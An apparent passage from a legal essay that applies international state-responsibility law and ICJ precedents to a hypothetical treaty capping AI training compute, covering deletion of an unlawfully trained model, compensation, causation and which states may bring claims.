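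Some copies may belong to customers. In the Forests of Central Rhodopia case, a dispute over forests that Bulgaria had taken from Greek claimants, the arbitrator refused restitution partly because third parties had since acquired rights in the forests. The Commission considers it relevant whether such parties acted in good faith and without notice of the claim. A hospital that licensed D's model before anyone had complained could make a good case for keeping it, at least for a while, but a company that bought a copy after State B's public protest could not. State B should therefore protest early and publicly.

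Suppose D had published the weights on the internet. Thousands of people might have copies within a day, and State A could not recall them. But Article 35 requires restitution "to the extent" that it is possible, so State A would still owe partial restitution. It could delete its own copies and D's, order websites on its territory to remove the files, and ask other governments to do the same. This might benefit State B only a little, because anyone who wanted the model could still find it. But State A could hardly call the burden disproportionate when it could download the deleted files again.

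If criminals had stolen the weights, State A would at least have to help find them by sharing what it knew about the theft and warning the states most at risk. When restitution fails, compensation becomes more important.

Even complete deletion would leave D's engineers with what they had learned, such as which data worked and which methods failed. State A cannot erase that knowledge, but Australia's response to Timor-Leste suggests a partial substitute. Australia's Attorney-General undertook that no part of the government would use the seized material for any purpose related to the arbitration, and promised not to seek out its contents. State A could similarly promise to keep D's training records sealed and not to use them in another project. Outsiders would have trouble checking that promise, especially once the engineers had changed jobs.

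State B might also demand the benefits that State A and D obtained from the model. Its claim is strongest for smaller models that D trained on the large one's answers, because they exist only as a result of the unlawful run and leaving them in place would let State A keep much of what it had gained. The claim is weaker for D's profits, which came from D's customers, not State B. Reparation under the Articles is meant to repair an injury, and the Commission says that compensation is not a punishment. If the model had designed a useful medicine, destroying the formula would help nobody, and the exception for disproportionate burdens would fairly clearly apply.

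### If State A only failed to prevent the run

In version 2, State A's wrongful act is an omission, and a state ends an omission by doing what it failed to do. While the run continues, the regulator must inspect D's site and order a halt. According to paragraph 448 of the climate opinion, cessation may require states to use all means at their disposal to reduce emissions. Foster (2025) infers in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that a state might have to cancel oil and gas licences. By the same reasoning, State A might have to cancel D's licence, or cut off D's electricity if D refused to stop.

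Under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the duty. On day 50 D has not reached the cap, so State A has not yet breached a pure duty of prevention. But the example treaty also includes a promise to inspect. If State A is neglecting inspections on day 50, State B can already demand that State A start them, which is far more useful than a claim on day 117.

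It is less clear whether the breach continues after the training run ends. The Commission gives two examples with different results. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian smelter were drifting into the United States, and Canada was in breach of its duty to prevent the damage for as long as the fumes continued. The other example is a duty to prevent the publication of certain information. Once the information is published, the duty may no longer serve a purpose, in which case the breach is over. A completed run looks more like the publication than the smelter, because the event that State A had to prevent has already happened.

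State A must still repair its system of supervision. Under Article 29 it remains bound by its promise to inspect, and it is in breach as long as its regulator has no inspectors, so cessation requires hiring them. But that duty concerns future training runs, and D's model was never State A's wrongful act. Whether State A must order the model's deletion therefore depends on restitution, and both sides have good arguments.

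If the regulator received a credible warning on day 30, State B would first argue that acting on it would have stopped the run below the cap, so the finished model would not exist. The duty to make full reparation applies to omissions as well as actions. State A also has the power to order deletion, if necessary by changing its law. If State A could leave the model in place, its economy would profit from its regulator's negligence.

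State A could reply that it promised only to try to prevent such a model. Even a careful regulator might have failed. The burden of deletion would also fall mainly on D, whose conduct is not attributable to State A. If State A had never passed a law against large training runs, D might have broken no law, and State A might have to compensate D.

Whether State A must order deletion should probably depend on when the warning came. If it came on day 30, the regulator's inaction is strongly linked to the model, and State A should have to order deletion unless it can show that a proper inspection would have failed. If the first warning came on day 200 and the regulator needed a week to stop the run, D would still have had a model trained on about 1.8 × 10^27 operations. Strictly, restitution would then mean going back to that model, which is itself well above the cap, so it would be of little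 use to State B.

State A may still have to act on the model's later behaviour. If State A knows that the model has damaged State B's banks and lets D keep running it, State B could complain of a new failure to prevent harm, but it would have to rely on a rule other than the cap. If State A adopted the run as its own, the dispute would be much more like version 1.

A short clause in the treaty would avoid most of this argument:

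*Each party shall ensure, within 30 days of a finding that a run on its territory exceeded the cap, the deletion of every model produced by that run that is within its jurisdiction.*

State A would then have its own duty to remove D's model, whoever had ordered the run. If State A did nothing for 30 days, it would be in continuing breach, and State B could demand cessation without proving what the regulator should have done on day 30. The clause needs the words "within its jurisdiction" because no government could honestly promise to delete copies in other countries. It also depends on someone making the finding, and a state that expected to lose its best model would have a strong reason to delay that.

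## How much the state must pay, and whether failing to prevent costs less

Deleting D's model would protect State B from further harm, but it would not return the $2 billion State B has already lost. State B can probably recover most of that money in version 1, where the ministry ordered the run. In version 2, it might recover everything or nothing, because the ICJ has treated failures to prevent harm in two very different ways.

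### What State B can claim

The basic standard comes from a 1928 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, on Poland's 1922 takeover of a German-owned nitrate plant at Chorzów. The court held that a state in breach must, as far as it can, undo the effects of its illegal act and bring about the situation that would probably have existed without it. Articles 31 and 34 of the ILC Articles adopt this standard, requiring full reparation through whatever combination of restitution, compensation and satisfaction achieves it.

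Compensation under Article 36 covers any loss that a court can express in money, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them. Suppose State B's banks lost $1.5 billion, its government spent $200 million on restoring the payment system, and its shops lost $300 million in profits while customers could not pay. State B can claim for its own losses and for those of its nationals. The banks' losses should be the easiest to prove. A shop that has traded for years can show what it normally earns in a week, but one that had planned to open that month would have difficulty proving what it would have earned. The International Law Commission cites an arbitration in which a new business lost its claim for profits because it had no record of earnings.

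State B may not recover all of its government's $200 million in costs. When Canada claimed for the debris of the Soviet satellite, it included only reasonable costs that the crash had directly caused and that it could calculate with reasonable certainty. State B could claim the cost of contractors and replacement equipment on the same basis. It would have more trouble recovering the salaries of officials who dealt with the crisis. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to compensate Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for the time its officials had spent dealing with the unlawful arrest of a ship, because that work was part of their normal functions.

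Compensation is not a punishment, so State B cannot demand $4 billion on the ground that the ministry broke the cap deliberately. It can ask for satisfaction under Article 37 for any injury that restitution and compensation leave unrepaired, typically an affront to the state itself. Satisfaction may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an apology or a court's declaration that State A acted unlawfully. It can also include disciplinary or criminal proceedings against the officials responsible, which State B might value more than an apology if the minister who ordered the run were still in office. Satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate State A.

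Interest could add substantially to what State A owes. Article 38 requires it when it is needed to ensure full reparation, and it runs from the date State A should have paid. At 4 percent simple interest, a five-year delay would add $400 million to a debt of $2 billion.

Compound interest is more controversial. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, questions whether investment tribunals' practice of awarding it belongs in the general law of state responsibility. He also wants the International Law Commission to consider what should happen when interest exceeds the original debt. In the Santa Elena case, Costa Rica expropriated a property worth $4.15 million and, 22 years later, was ordered to pay about $16 million. Over the same period at 4 percent, State B would earn $1.76 billion in simple interest or about $2.74 billion in compound interest.

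State B's own conduct can reduce the award. Under Article 39, reparation takes account of any wilful or negligent contribution to the injury by the injured state or by the people or companies for whom it claims. If State B's central bank had ignored its auditors' warnings about the passwords that the model later used, a court might award less.

An injured state also cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. Suppose State B could have disconnected its banks on the second day of the attack but waited three weeks, and $400 million of the damage occurred during the delay. It might then recover only $1.6 billion. But a government that hesitates before closing every bank in the country may well be acting reasonably.

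### Proving that the breach caused the loss

State B must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The ICJ confirmed in paragraph 433 of its climate opinion that the question of causation arises only when a claimant asks for reparation. The Court considered the existing test flexible enough for climate change, but a claimant must satisfy it on the facts of each case. In paragraph 435, it rejected some participants' argument that causation was impossible to establish for climate change and others' argument that the Court should presume it.

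Other tribunals have asked whether the loss was foreseeable, or whether the breach was its proximate cause. Oyarzábal notes that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided claims from the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000, thought the choice of wording often made no difference to the result.

The purpose of the obligation can matter more. The International Law Commission's relevant factors include whether the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm and whether state organs caused the harm deliberately. States would presumably cap training because they feared what very large models might do, so an attack on State B's banks fits the purpose of the cap. If D's data centre had instead overloaded a shared electricity grid and caused a blackout in State B, the cap would be a weaker basis for the claim, because a lawful run on the same chips could have caused the same blackout.

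The climate opinion divides causation into two questions, and an AI case would need to do the same. A court would first ask whether D's model caused the damage, and then how much of the damage resulted from State A's breach. The example assumes that State B can prove the model's role. In version 1, State A could still argue that a lawful model would have caused part of the same loss. Suppose D would otherwise have trained a model just below the cap, and experts find that this smaller model would have done $300 million of damage. State A could then reasonably argue that it owes only $1.7 billion. If D had never planned a smaller model, the argument would be much weaker.

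Experts can test this part of the dispute by running D's model and its earlier checkpoints against a copy of State B's systems. Most historical claims cannot be tested this way; nobody can repeat a war with a different government in charge, for example. The tests would be imperfect, because a checkpoint is not a finished model, but they would provide far better evidence than speculation about what a smaller model might have done.

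Other people may also have contributed to the loss. If criminals directed the model at State B's banks, State A could argue that they caused the damage. In the climate opinion, the ICJ held that concurrent causes do not by themselves free a state from its duty to make reparation. The International Law Commission goes further, taking the view that the responsible state must pay for the whole loss except any part that can be separated from the breach and attributed to another cause. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain recovered its full claim of £843,947, although Albania had not laid the mines.

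The Zafiro case of 1925 was even more favourable to the claimant. The crew of an American naval supply ship had looted British property in the Philippines, but Filipino insurgents had probably done some of the damage. Because nobody could tell how much damage each group had done, the tribunal held the United States liable for all of it. It then refused to award interest, apparently as a rough adjustment for the damage the crew had not done.

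Suppose a model from a developer in another state had attacked State B's banks at the same time as D's model. If computer logs showed that the other model alone caused $600 million of the loss, State A would owe $1.4 billion. If the logs could not separate the losses caused by the two attacks, State A would be liable for the full $2 billion under the Commission's approach.

The ICJ has been less definite. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), it said that one actor may have to make full reparation in some situations, while in others a court should divide responsibility among several. When the Court quoted this passage in its climate opinion, it left out the words about full reparation. State A would certainly point to that omission, though the Court did not say it was abandoning *Corfu Channel*.

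### Two awards by the International Court of Justice

Even a claimant that proves causation may recover much less than it asked for. In 2018 the ICJ awarded Costa Rica $378,890.59 of the about $6.7 million it had claimed for the damage Nicaragua did by digging channels and felling trees in a Costa Rican wetland. The award consisted of $120,000 for lost environmental goods and services, $2,708.39 for restoration, $236,032.16 for expenses and $20,150.04 in interest.

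The Court had no market price for a wetland and did not accept either side's method of valuing one. It assessed the damage to the area as a whole, taking account of the trees' importance and the wetland's ability to recover, and awarded compensation despite the lack of precise evidence. But it awarded nearly twice as much for expenses, which Costa Rica could document, as for the environmental damage, so State B has reason to keep records of its own expenses.

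The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had a much larger claim against Uganda, whose forces had fought on its territory from 1998 to 2003. The ICJ had held Uganda responsible in 2005 and left the parties to negotiate the amount. They failed to agree, so the Court decided it in 2022. Its awards, compared with the DRC's final claims, were:

| Damage | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | $4,350 million | $225 million |
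| Property | $240 million | $40 million |
| Natural resources | $1,044 million | $60 million |
| The wider economy | $5,714 million | Nothing |

The Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in total, less than 3 percent of the amount claimed under these headings. It set five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026 (Ventura, *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*).

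Uganda argued that the DRC must identify each victim or damaged building, along with the place and date. The International Court of Justice considered this unrealistic for injuries on such a scale and awarded global sums, each covering a whole category of damage. A court may do this in exceptional cases, when the evidence leaves no doubt that the breach caused a substantiated injury but does not allow a precise valuation. The sum must fall within the range that the evidence indicates, and the court may take fairness into account.

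This method lets claimants recover something when records no longer exist, but it makes the result hard to predict. The $225 million covered deaths, injuries, sexual violence, the use of child soldiers and the displacement of whole communities. The Court did not set a separate amount for each, so another claimant would find it difficult to use the figure to estimate the award for a particular harm. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* notes that the ruling raised new questions about evidence and the judicial function.

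The claim for damage to the wider economy failed for lack of evidence. Two experts at the University of Kinshasa had estimated the war's effect on national output with a model developed by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. Uganda then hired Collier and Hoeffler, who criticised how the study had used their model. The Court found neither a sufficient causal link nor a basis for even a rough estimate. It did not decide whether a state could ever recover for such damage.

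State B should expect similar resistance if it claims that the attack frightened investors and reduced national growth. Its $2 billion claim is much stronger, because bank records and repair bills can establish most of it. If a court discounted that claim as heavily as the DRC's, it would award about $57 million, but it would have little reason to apply such a discount unless the attack had also destroyed the records.

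### Serbia paid nothing, while Uganda had to disprove causation

In Bosnia's genocide case, the ICJ decided in 2007 that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the killings at Srebrenica. Bosnia asked for compensation, but the Court said it could award this only if it could conclude, with a sufficient degree of certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had met its obligations. Serbia had significant influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, but Bosnia had not shown that using it would have stopped them. The Court therefore awarded no money for the failure to prevent and gave Bosnia a declaration of the breach as satisfaction.

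Serbia breached its duty by failing to act, even though it was uncertain whether its influence would have worked. Because of that uncertainty, however, it did not have to pay compensation. A state can therefore breach a duty to prevent a catastrophe without owing compensation for the catastrophe itself.

Uganda was in a worse position in Ituri, a district of the DRC that its army occupied. As the occupying power, it had to act against abuses by rebel groups, including those acting independently, and it had failed to do so. Citing the Srebrenica judgment, Uganda argued that the DRC must prove that a diligent occupier would have prevented each loss. The International Court of Justice instead required Uganda to prove that its failure had not caused a particular loss. Without that proof, the Court could conclude that Uganda owed reparation.

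The Court treated the cases differently because it had confined its 2007 ruling to the duty to prevent in the Genocide Convention, and because Uganda's case involved an occupation. It applied a different rule outside Ituri, where it had found that Uganda neither controlled the rebel groups nor breached a duty of vigilance over them. Uganda therefore owed nothing for the damage those groups had done. But where Uganda had supported a group, the Court would examine whether that support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of the injury.

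The two judgments can be reconciled on this basis. An occupying army controls a district and has legal duties to keep order there, so it is reasonable to presume that it could have prevented abuses. Serbia was trying, or should have been trying, to influence forces in another country. But a state can also have control without being an occupier. State A controls its own territory, and its authority over a domestic company is at least as secure as a foreign army's authority over rebels. If control is the reason for reversing the burden of proof, State B has a good argument for reversing it in version 2.

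The Corfu Channel case partly supports State B. Albania was liable for the consequences of an omission in its own waters, and the case involved no occupation. But the causal link was much simpler, because a warning could have kept the British ships out of the minefield. The case does not establish that a state must disprove causation whenever something goes wrong on its territory.

The climate opinion is a stronger authority for State A. The duties in that opinion include supervising private companies at home, which is very close to State A's duty to supervise D. Some participants asked the Court to presume causation, which would have been similar to the Ituri rule, and the Court refused. It cited its 2022 judgment for the general requirement of a causal link and did not extend the reversed burden beyond occupation.

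The better reading is probably that State B must prove causation in version 2, but that State A's control should make it easier to prove. The Court accepts that the burden of proof can be flexible when one side is better placed to establish certain facts. It also allows inferences from indirect evidence, as it did in the Corfu Channel case. State B could use State A's enforcement record. If State A's regulator had inspected nine earlier runs and stopped each within a week, State A could hardly argue that inspecting D would have been pointless. But the Court may not simply presume that documents State A has failed to produce would have helped State B.

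The International Law Commission's current work could affect this question. In the 2024 proposal for its project, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, Paparinskis assumed that a breach has the same consequences whichever obligation a state has broken, unless a special rule applies. Oyarzábal disagrees and would adapt compensation to the underlying obligation. He argues that causation cannot be separated from that obligation, because the ICJ has said that the required causal link may vary with the rule and the injury. His approach would give State B more room to argue that a duty to inspect data centres deserves its own test, but it would make awards harder to predict until a court decided what that test was.

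### The $2 billion claim when prevention was likely but not certain

Suppose the regulator received a credible warning on day 30 and did nothing. State B's experts estimate that a proper inspection had a 90 percent chance of discovering the run. If inspectors had discovered it, the government would have had an 80 percent chance of stopping D before it reached the cap. The overall chance of success was therefore:

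0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

State A's negligence has deprived State B of a 72 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The example assumes that there would have been no damage if the run had stopped below the cap. The amount State A owes depends on how the court treats the 28 percent chance that the loss would have happened even with diligence. The court could follow the Srebrenica judgment, apply the Ituri rule, or award a share of the loss equal to the probability that diligence would have prevented it.

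| Chance that diligence would have worked | Srebrenica approach | Ituri approach | Proportional award |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95 percent | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 72 percent | Probably nothing | $2 billion | $1.44 billion |
| 20 percent | Nothing | Perhaps nothing | $400 million |

The entries for the first two approaches are estimates, since the ICJ has never said what percentage amounts to sufficient certainty. It has said that the standard of proof may depend on how grave the alleged conduct is. Breaking a training cap is much less grave than failing to prevent genocide, so State B could argue that 72 percent is enough. Many national courts would accept that figure in an ordinary civil case. If an inspection had only a 20 percent chance of success, State A might satisfy even the Ituri rule by showing that it would very probably have failed.

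A proportional award seems fairer than either extreme, and some national legal systems do compensate people for the loss of a chance. But the ICJ's judgments do not clearly authorise such an award here. A global sum is for cases where the claimant has shown that a breach caused damage but the amount is uncertain. In State B's case, it is uncertain whether State A's breach caused the loss at all.

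The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission provides a better argument. It observed, as the 2022 judgment notes, that bodies handling injuries to large numbers of people had accepted weaker proof and reduced their awards to reflect the uncertainty. State B could ask for the same approach. State A would reply that this practice developed for wars with thousands of victims and is unnecessary in a dispute about one data centre.

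The court should also calculate the 72 percent as if State A had met all its obligations. State A could not lower the figure by saying that its regulator had no right of entry, because a diligent state would have provided one. Otherwise a government could reduce its liability by making its regulator weaker. State A could still rely on facts outside its control, such as evidence that D had prepared convincing false records.

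If the first warning came on day 200, a regulator that stopped the run a week later would still have left D with a model well above the cap. Experts could test the checkpoint from the day the run would have stopped. If that checkpoint could have caused $500 million of the damage, the regulator's inaction would account for at most the other $1.5 billion. If there was a 72 percent chance that the regulator would have stopped the run that week, a proportional award would be 72 percent of that $1.5 billion, or $1.08 billion.

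These rules affect how much State A gains from keeping its orders secret. Assume the ministry ordered the run by telephone and the order has a 30 percent chance of becoming public. If it did, State A would owe $2 billion. If not, State B would have to rely on the failure to inspect, with its 72 percent chance of success. State A's expected bill would be $600 million if that second claim earned nothing, about $1.6 billion with a proportional award, and $2 billion under the Ituri rule. Secrecy would save State A as much as $1.4 billion in the first case and nothing under the Ituri rule.

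A treaty could settle the matter by requiring a state that neglects its inspections to compensate victims unless it shows that proper inspections would have failed. That seems fair, since State A knows more about its regulator and controls access to the data centre. The rule would still let State A avoid payment if D would have defeated even a careful inspection.

### The gap that diligence leaves

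Deep-seabed mining is another industry in which private companies operate with a government's support, because a company may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state sponsors it. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what a sponsoring state would owe if the company caused damage. The Chamber considered the question in 2011.

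The Chamber held that a sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own responsibilities and the claimant proves that the failure caused damage. A state with suitable laws and effective supervision owes nothing, even if the company it sponsors causes a disaster. The Chamber also rejected the idea that the state should automatically pay whatever the company could not.

This can leave victims without full compensation, as the Chamber acknowledged. The company might have too little money to pay, and the sponsor would owe nothing if it had done everything the law required or if its carelessness did not cause the damage. The Chamber suggested that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund to cover such losses.

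Suppose D has $300 million in assets and $200 million in insurance, and State B's victims can collect all of it. They would still be $1.5 billion short. If State A had ordered the run, it would have to cover the difference. If D had instead deceived State A's regulator despite a careful inspection, State A would owe nothing. The victims lose the same amount either way, which is a strong reason to create a fund or require insurance, but not a very good reason to treat a careful regulator as negligent.

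The Chamber's opinion helps State A, though the reasoning depends partly on the detailed liability rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which make a sponsoring state liable only if damage occurs. State A's failure to inspect would breach the example treaty even if D's model never harmed anyone. In that case, State B could demand inspections and perhaps an apology, but it would have no financial loss to recover.

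The Chamber also held that rich and poor sponsoring states generally have the same responsibilities. It was concerned that mining companies would otherwise set up in states with weaker rules, as shipowners do when they register ships under flags of convenience. AI developers could have a similar incentive if a poor host country owed less for a badly supervised data centre.

### Losses that no state could pay

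The duty to make full reparation has no upper limit, so a state could owe $2 trillion if a model caused that much damage, and few states could pay it. The International Law Commission considered the danger of crippling awards in 2001 and replied that each form of reparation has its own limit. Compensation covers only damage caused by the breach, excluding indirect or remote losses. That limit does not help a state whose breach directly caused more damage than it can afford to compensate.

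The 1996 draft of the ILC Articles provided that reparation must never deprive a state's population of its means of subsistence, but the final version omitted this rule. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission later returned to the issue because both countries were very poor, and considered whether an award should take account of how much a state could pay while still meeting its people's basic needs.

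Uganda argued that its ability to pay should limit the compensation it owed the DRC, and the DRC replied that only the injury should matter. In 2022, the ICJ found that Uganda could afford the $325 million on the court's payment terms, so it did not have to decide whether inability to pay would have reduced the award.

The International Law Commission's guide to its current project, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, records that the Commission took up the subject in May 2025 and appointed Mārtiņš Paparinskis as Special Rapporteur. According to Oyarzábal, who supported the proposal on 10 July, Paparinskis's first report, dated 10 March 2026, proposes considering a safeguard against crippling compensation. The work is still in progress, and the ILC Articles do not yet contain such a safeguard.

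Oyarzábal's main concern is that large awards to foreign investors may discourage governments from regulating in the public interest. He suggests considering whether a legitimate public purpose, such as protecting human rights or the environment, should affect the amount. This reasoning does not fit version 2 well, because State A would owe money for failing to regulate D, and a large award would give other governments a reason to regulate more. The argument is stronger in version 1 if the ministry ordered the run for an urgent public purpose, but reducing the award for that reason would weaken the cap whenever a government could describe its project as beneficial.

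A better reason for a safeguard is that the people who would bear the cost may have had no part in the breach. If a country has an annual public budget of $10 billion, paying State B at once would take a fifth of it. Spreading the debt over 20 years would reduce this to $100 million a year, or 1 percent of the budget, before interest. A court should consider instalments before reducing the debt, because State B's citizens did not cause the damage either, and State B may be the poorer country.

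If only poor countries could use a safeguard, a wealthy developer might place its data centre in a small state whose liability a court would limit, and keep most of the profits elsewhere. The rule should count money available from the developer, its insurers and any state that supported the project. It should protect schools and hospitals in the host country, but not the people who chose that country because it could not pay.

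For the largest disasters, even a generous award could amount to little for each victim. In the DRC's case, the ICJ estimated that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. If the entire $225 million awarded for injuries to people had gone to those deaths alone, it would have come to between $15,000 and $22,500 per death. If a model caused human extinction, nobody would be left to claim, so the risk of extinction would not increase the compensation a government could expect to pay for ordering the training run. Preventing that outcome has to depend on inspections and the power to halt training.

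## Which states may demand compliance and reparation

State B has clearly a right to complain because it lost $2 billion. State C's right is less clear because it suffered no damage, although it made the same promise as State A and kept it.

On the older view, a breach concerns only the state that committed it and the state it harmed. In 1966 the ICJ dismissed Ethiopia and Liberia's case against South Africa over its administration of South West Africa, now Namibia. South Africa had extended apartheid to the territory, but the Court held that the applicants had no legal right or interest of their own in how it treated the inhabitants. On the rival view, some obligations protect an interest that all the parties share, so any party may enforce them.

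The older view lets the two states most concerned reach a settlement, and it makes it harder for a government to use another state's injury as an excuse to pursue a rival, but it would work badly for a training cap. If State C discovered D's run on day 200, the run would have been unlawful for almost three months, yet the unfinished model would have hurt nobody. If only a victim could complain, the parties would have to wait for the kind of disaster they adopted the cap to prevent. Even after the damage, State B might keep quiet because it bought its chips from State A.

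Article 42 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility defines an injured state, which can use every remedy in the Articles. Article 48 gives other states a shorter list of claims. A government needs neither article to criticise State A or send it a note of protest. According to the Commission, it needs a specific entitlement only for more formal steps, such as demanding compensation, starting a court case or taking countermeasures.

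### Three ways to be an injured state

Under Article 42(a), a state is injured if the responsible state owed it the obligation individually. This covers every breach of a treaty between two states and some breaches of treaties with many parties. For example, almost every state is a party to the main treaty on diplomatic relations, but a host government owes the duty to protect an embassy to the state that the embassy represents. If the AI treaty gave State B's inspectors the right to visit D's site on a particular day and State A turned them away, State B would probably be injured under Article 42(a).

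State A owes the cap itself to all the parties together, so Article 42(b) applies. A state can meet one of its two tests by showing that the breach "specially affects" it. The Commission's example is pollution on the high seas that reaches the beaches of a few coastal states or closes their fisheries. Article 42 sets no minimum loss, but the breach must affect the state in a way that distinguishes it from the others. State B meets this test easily. If a model caused every party the same loss, they would struggle to meet the test, although a court seems very unlikely to hold that none of them was injured.

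Under the other test in Article 42(b), every other party is an injured state if the breach is of a kind "radically to change the position of all the other States" in performing the obligation from then on, whether or not any of them has suffered a loss. The Commission's examples are disarmament treaties, treaties creating nuclear-free zones, and other treaties in which each party's performance effectively depends on that of all the others. State C's best chance of qualifying as an injured state is to show that a training cap is this kind of obligation.

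### Whether a training cap is like a disarmament treaty

State C has a good argument because its developers could have trained a larger model, but gave up profits, and perhaps a military advantage, on the understanding that State A's developers would do the same. Once D has a model trained with four times the permitted computation, State C's restraint puts it at a disadvantage. A state that has destroyed its missiles is in a similar position when it learns that its rival has kept some.

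State A could reply that the cap is a safety rule. If the parties believed that models above the cap might escape human control, State C would have reason to stay below it whatever State A did, just as a party to a human rights treaty has no reason to start torturing prisoners because another party has. This argument has some force, and the treaty's preamble and negotiating record would show how far the parties shared that belief. But a government can fear very large models and also fear being the only one without them, and states willing to stay below the cap whatever others did would have had little need for a treaty.

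A stronger objection is that the breach may be too small to meet this test. The Commission wanted the test to be narrow, and warned that not every breach of even a disarmament treaty would meet it. A run of 1.01 × 10^27 operations exceeds the cap by 1 percent and would hardly change anyone's position. Whether a run four times the cap would do so depends on what the extra computation achieved, which is partly a technical question, and on which state broke the rule. State C might reasonably reconsider its own restraint after a breach by its main rival, but would have less reason to after a breach by a small country whose only large data centre has since closed.

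In version 1, where the ministry ordered D's run, State C probably qualifies because State A deliberately took the advantage that all the parties had agreed to forgo. Version 2 is more doubtful. D's model gives State A's economy the same advantage, but a regulator's failure does not show that State A has abandoned the agreement, particularly if the government responds by hiring inspectors. If the regulator neglected its inspections but no large run took place, State C would almost certainly not qualify.

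Classifying the cap in this way could allow a single breach to destroy the treaty. The Commission modelled Article 42 on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs when a breach allows other parties to suspend or end a treaty. If the breach of an interdependent treaty is serious enough, any other party may suspend the treaty in its relations with all the parties, not just with the one at fault. State C could therefore respond to D's run by suspending the cap towards everyone, including State B, and starting a run of its own, though the threat of this might deter State A.

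Negotiators could keep the benefit and remove most of the danger with an express clause:

*Every party is an injured state in relation to a run above the cap. No party may suspend the cap in response unless the conference of the parties agrees.*

As an injured state, State C could demand cessation, guarantees and restitution on its own behalf. The Commission gives the example of a party to the Antarctic Treaty claiming sovereignty over an unclaimed part of Antarctica. Every other party could demand the annulment of that claim, even without losing money. State C could likewise demand the deletion of D's model, but it could demand compensation only for a financial loss. Under Article 46, injured states may each bring a claim, but their remedies may differ. In the Wimbledon case, four states complained in the 1920s that Germany had refused a ship passage through the Kiel Canal, and only France,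 which represented the ship's operator, won compensation. If two states had shared responsibility for D's run, Article 47 would prevent State B from recovering its $2 billion twice.

### What the other parties may claim

Even if State C is not injured, Article 48 lets it invoke another state's responsibility in two situations. The first is the breach of an obligation *erga omnes partes* ("towards all the parties"), which the responsible state owes to a group of states that includes State C and which protects a collective interest of the group. The second is the breach of an obligation *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole, so any state may invoke the breach.

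The International Court of Justice summarised the available claims in paragraph 443 of its climate opinion. A state that is not injured may ask for cessation and guarantees of non-repetition. It may also ask for reparation in the interest of the injured state or of those whom the obligation protects, but not for itself. For State C, the difference looks like this:

| Claim | If State C is injured | If it relies on Article 48 |
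|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run that is still going on | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantees against another run | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion of the model as restitution | On its own account | Only in State B's interest |
| State B's $2 billion | No, since the loss is State B's | Possibly, for State B |
| An apology to State C | Yes | No |

Whether State A keeps the model could depend on the third row. Suppose State A pays State B $500 million and State B waives everything else. According to the Commission, a valid waiver by the injured state, or by all of them if there are several, may rule out any claim for reparation. If State B is the only injured state, State C may lose its claim to have the model deleted as restitution, in which case State A will have bought the right to keep the model at a fairly low price. If State C is also injured, State B cannot waive State C's claim.

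State B's waiver would not release State A from duties it still owes to the whole group. State C could still demand guarantees that State A will not repeat the training run. If the treaty also banned possession of the model, State C could demand its deletion as cessation of the breach.

### How the Court came to accept these claims

The ICJ first described obligations *erga omnes* in its 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment. Belgium had claimed compensation from Spain for Belgian shareholders in Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that operated in Spain. The Court rejected the claim because the right to complain about harm to the company belonged to Canada. It contrasted duties owed to a particular state with a state's obligations to the international community as a whole, which are "the concern of all States". Its examples included the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and racial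 discrimination. Belgium's claim involved none of these, so the passage did not affect the result, and the Court did not explain who could sue over a breach or what they could ask for.

In Belgium v. Senegal (2012), the ICJ turned the idea into a right to bring a case. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, was living in Senegal, and victims had accused him of torture. The Convention against Torture required Senegal either to extradite him or to submit his case for prosecution. Belgium said that it had a special interest because its own courts were investigating him, but the ICJ found no need to decide that. It held that all parties to the Convention had a common interest in preventing torture and denying torturers a refuge, so any party could ask the Court to end the breach. The Court required Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite him.

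The facts of Whaling in the Antarctic (2014) are closer to a training cap. A whaling treaty had set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, and Japan continued to issue permits for what it called scientific research. Australia sued without claiming that Japan had injured it in particular. The ICJ found that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. A training cap would probably also involve a numerical limit and an activity that governments license others to carry out. But Japan did not challenge Australia's standing and the Court did not discuss it, so the judgment is fairly weak authority for State C.

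Myanmar did challenge standing when The Gambia, a West African country, sued it in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, no uninjured state had brought a case under the Genocide Convention before. Myanmar (2021) argued in its preliminary objections that the Convention did not allow parties to sue only in the common interest. Even if it did, Myanmar said, an uninjured state's right to sue ranked behind that of a state the breach had specially affected. Myanmar had Bangladesh in mind, because hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled there.

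The Court rejected both arguments by fifteen votes to one. Under the ICJ's *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), a party needs no special interest to sue, the victims' nationality does not matter, and the effects on Bangladesh do not limit other parties' rights. Judge Xue Hanqin dissented, arguing that a common interest in compliance does not by itself entitle every party to sue. She added that Belgium had its own connection to the Habré case through its criminal investigation.

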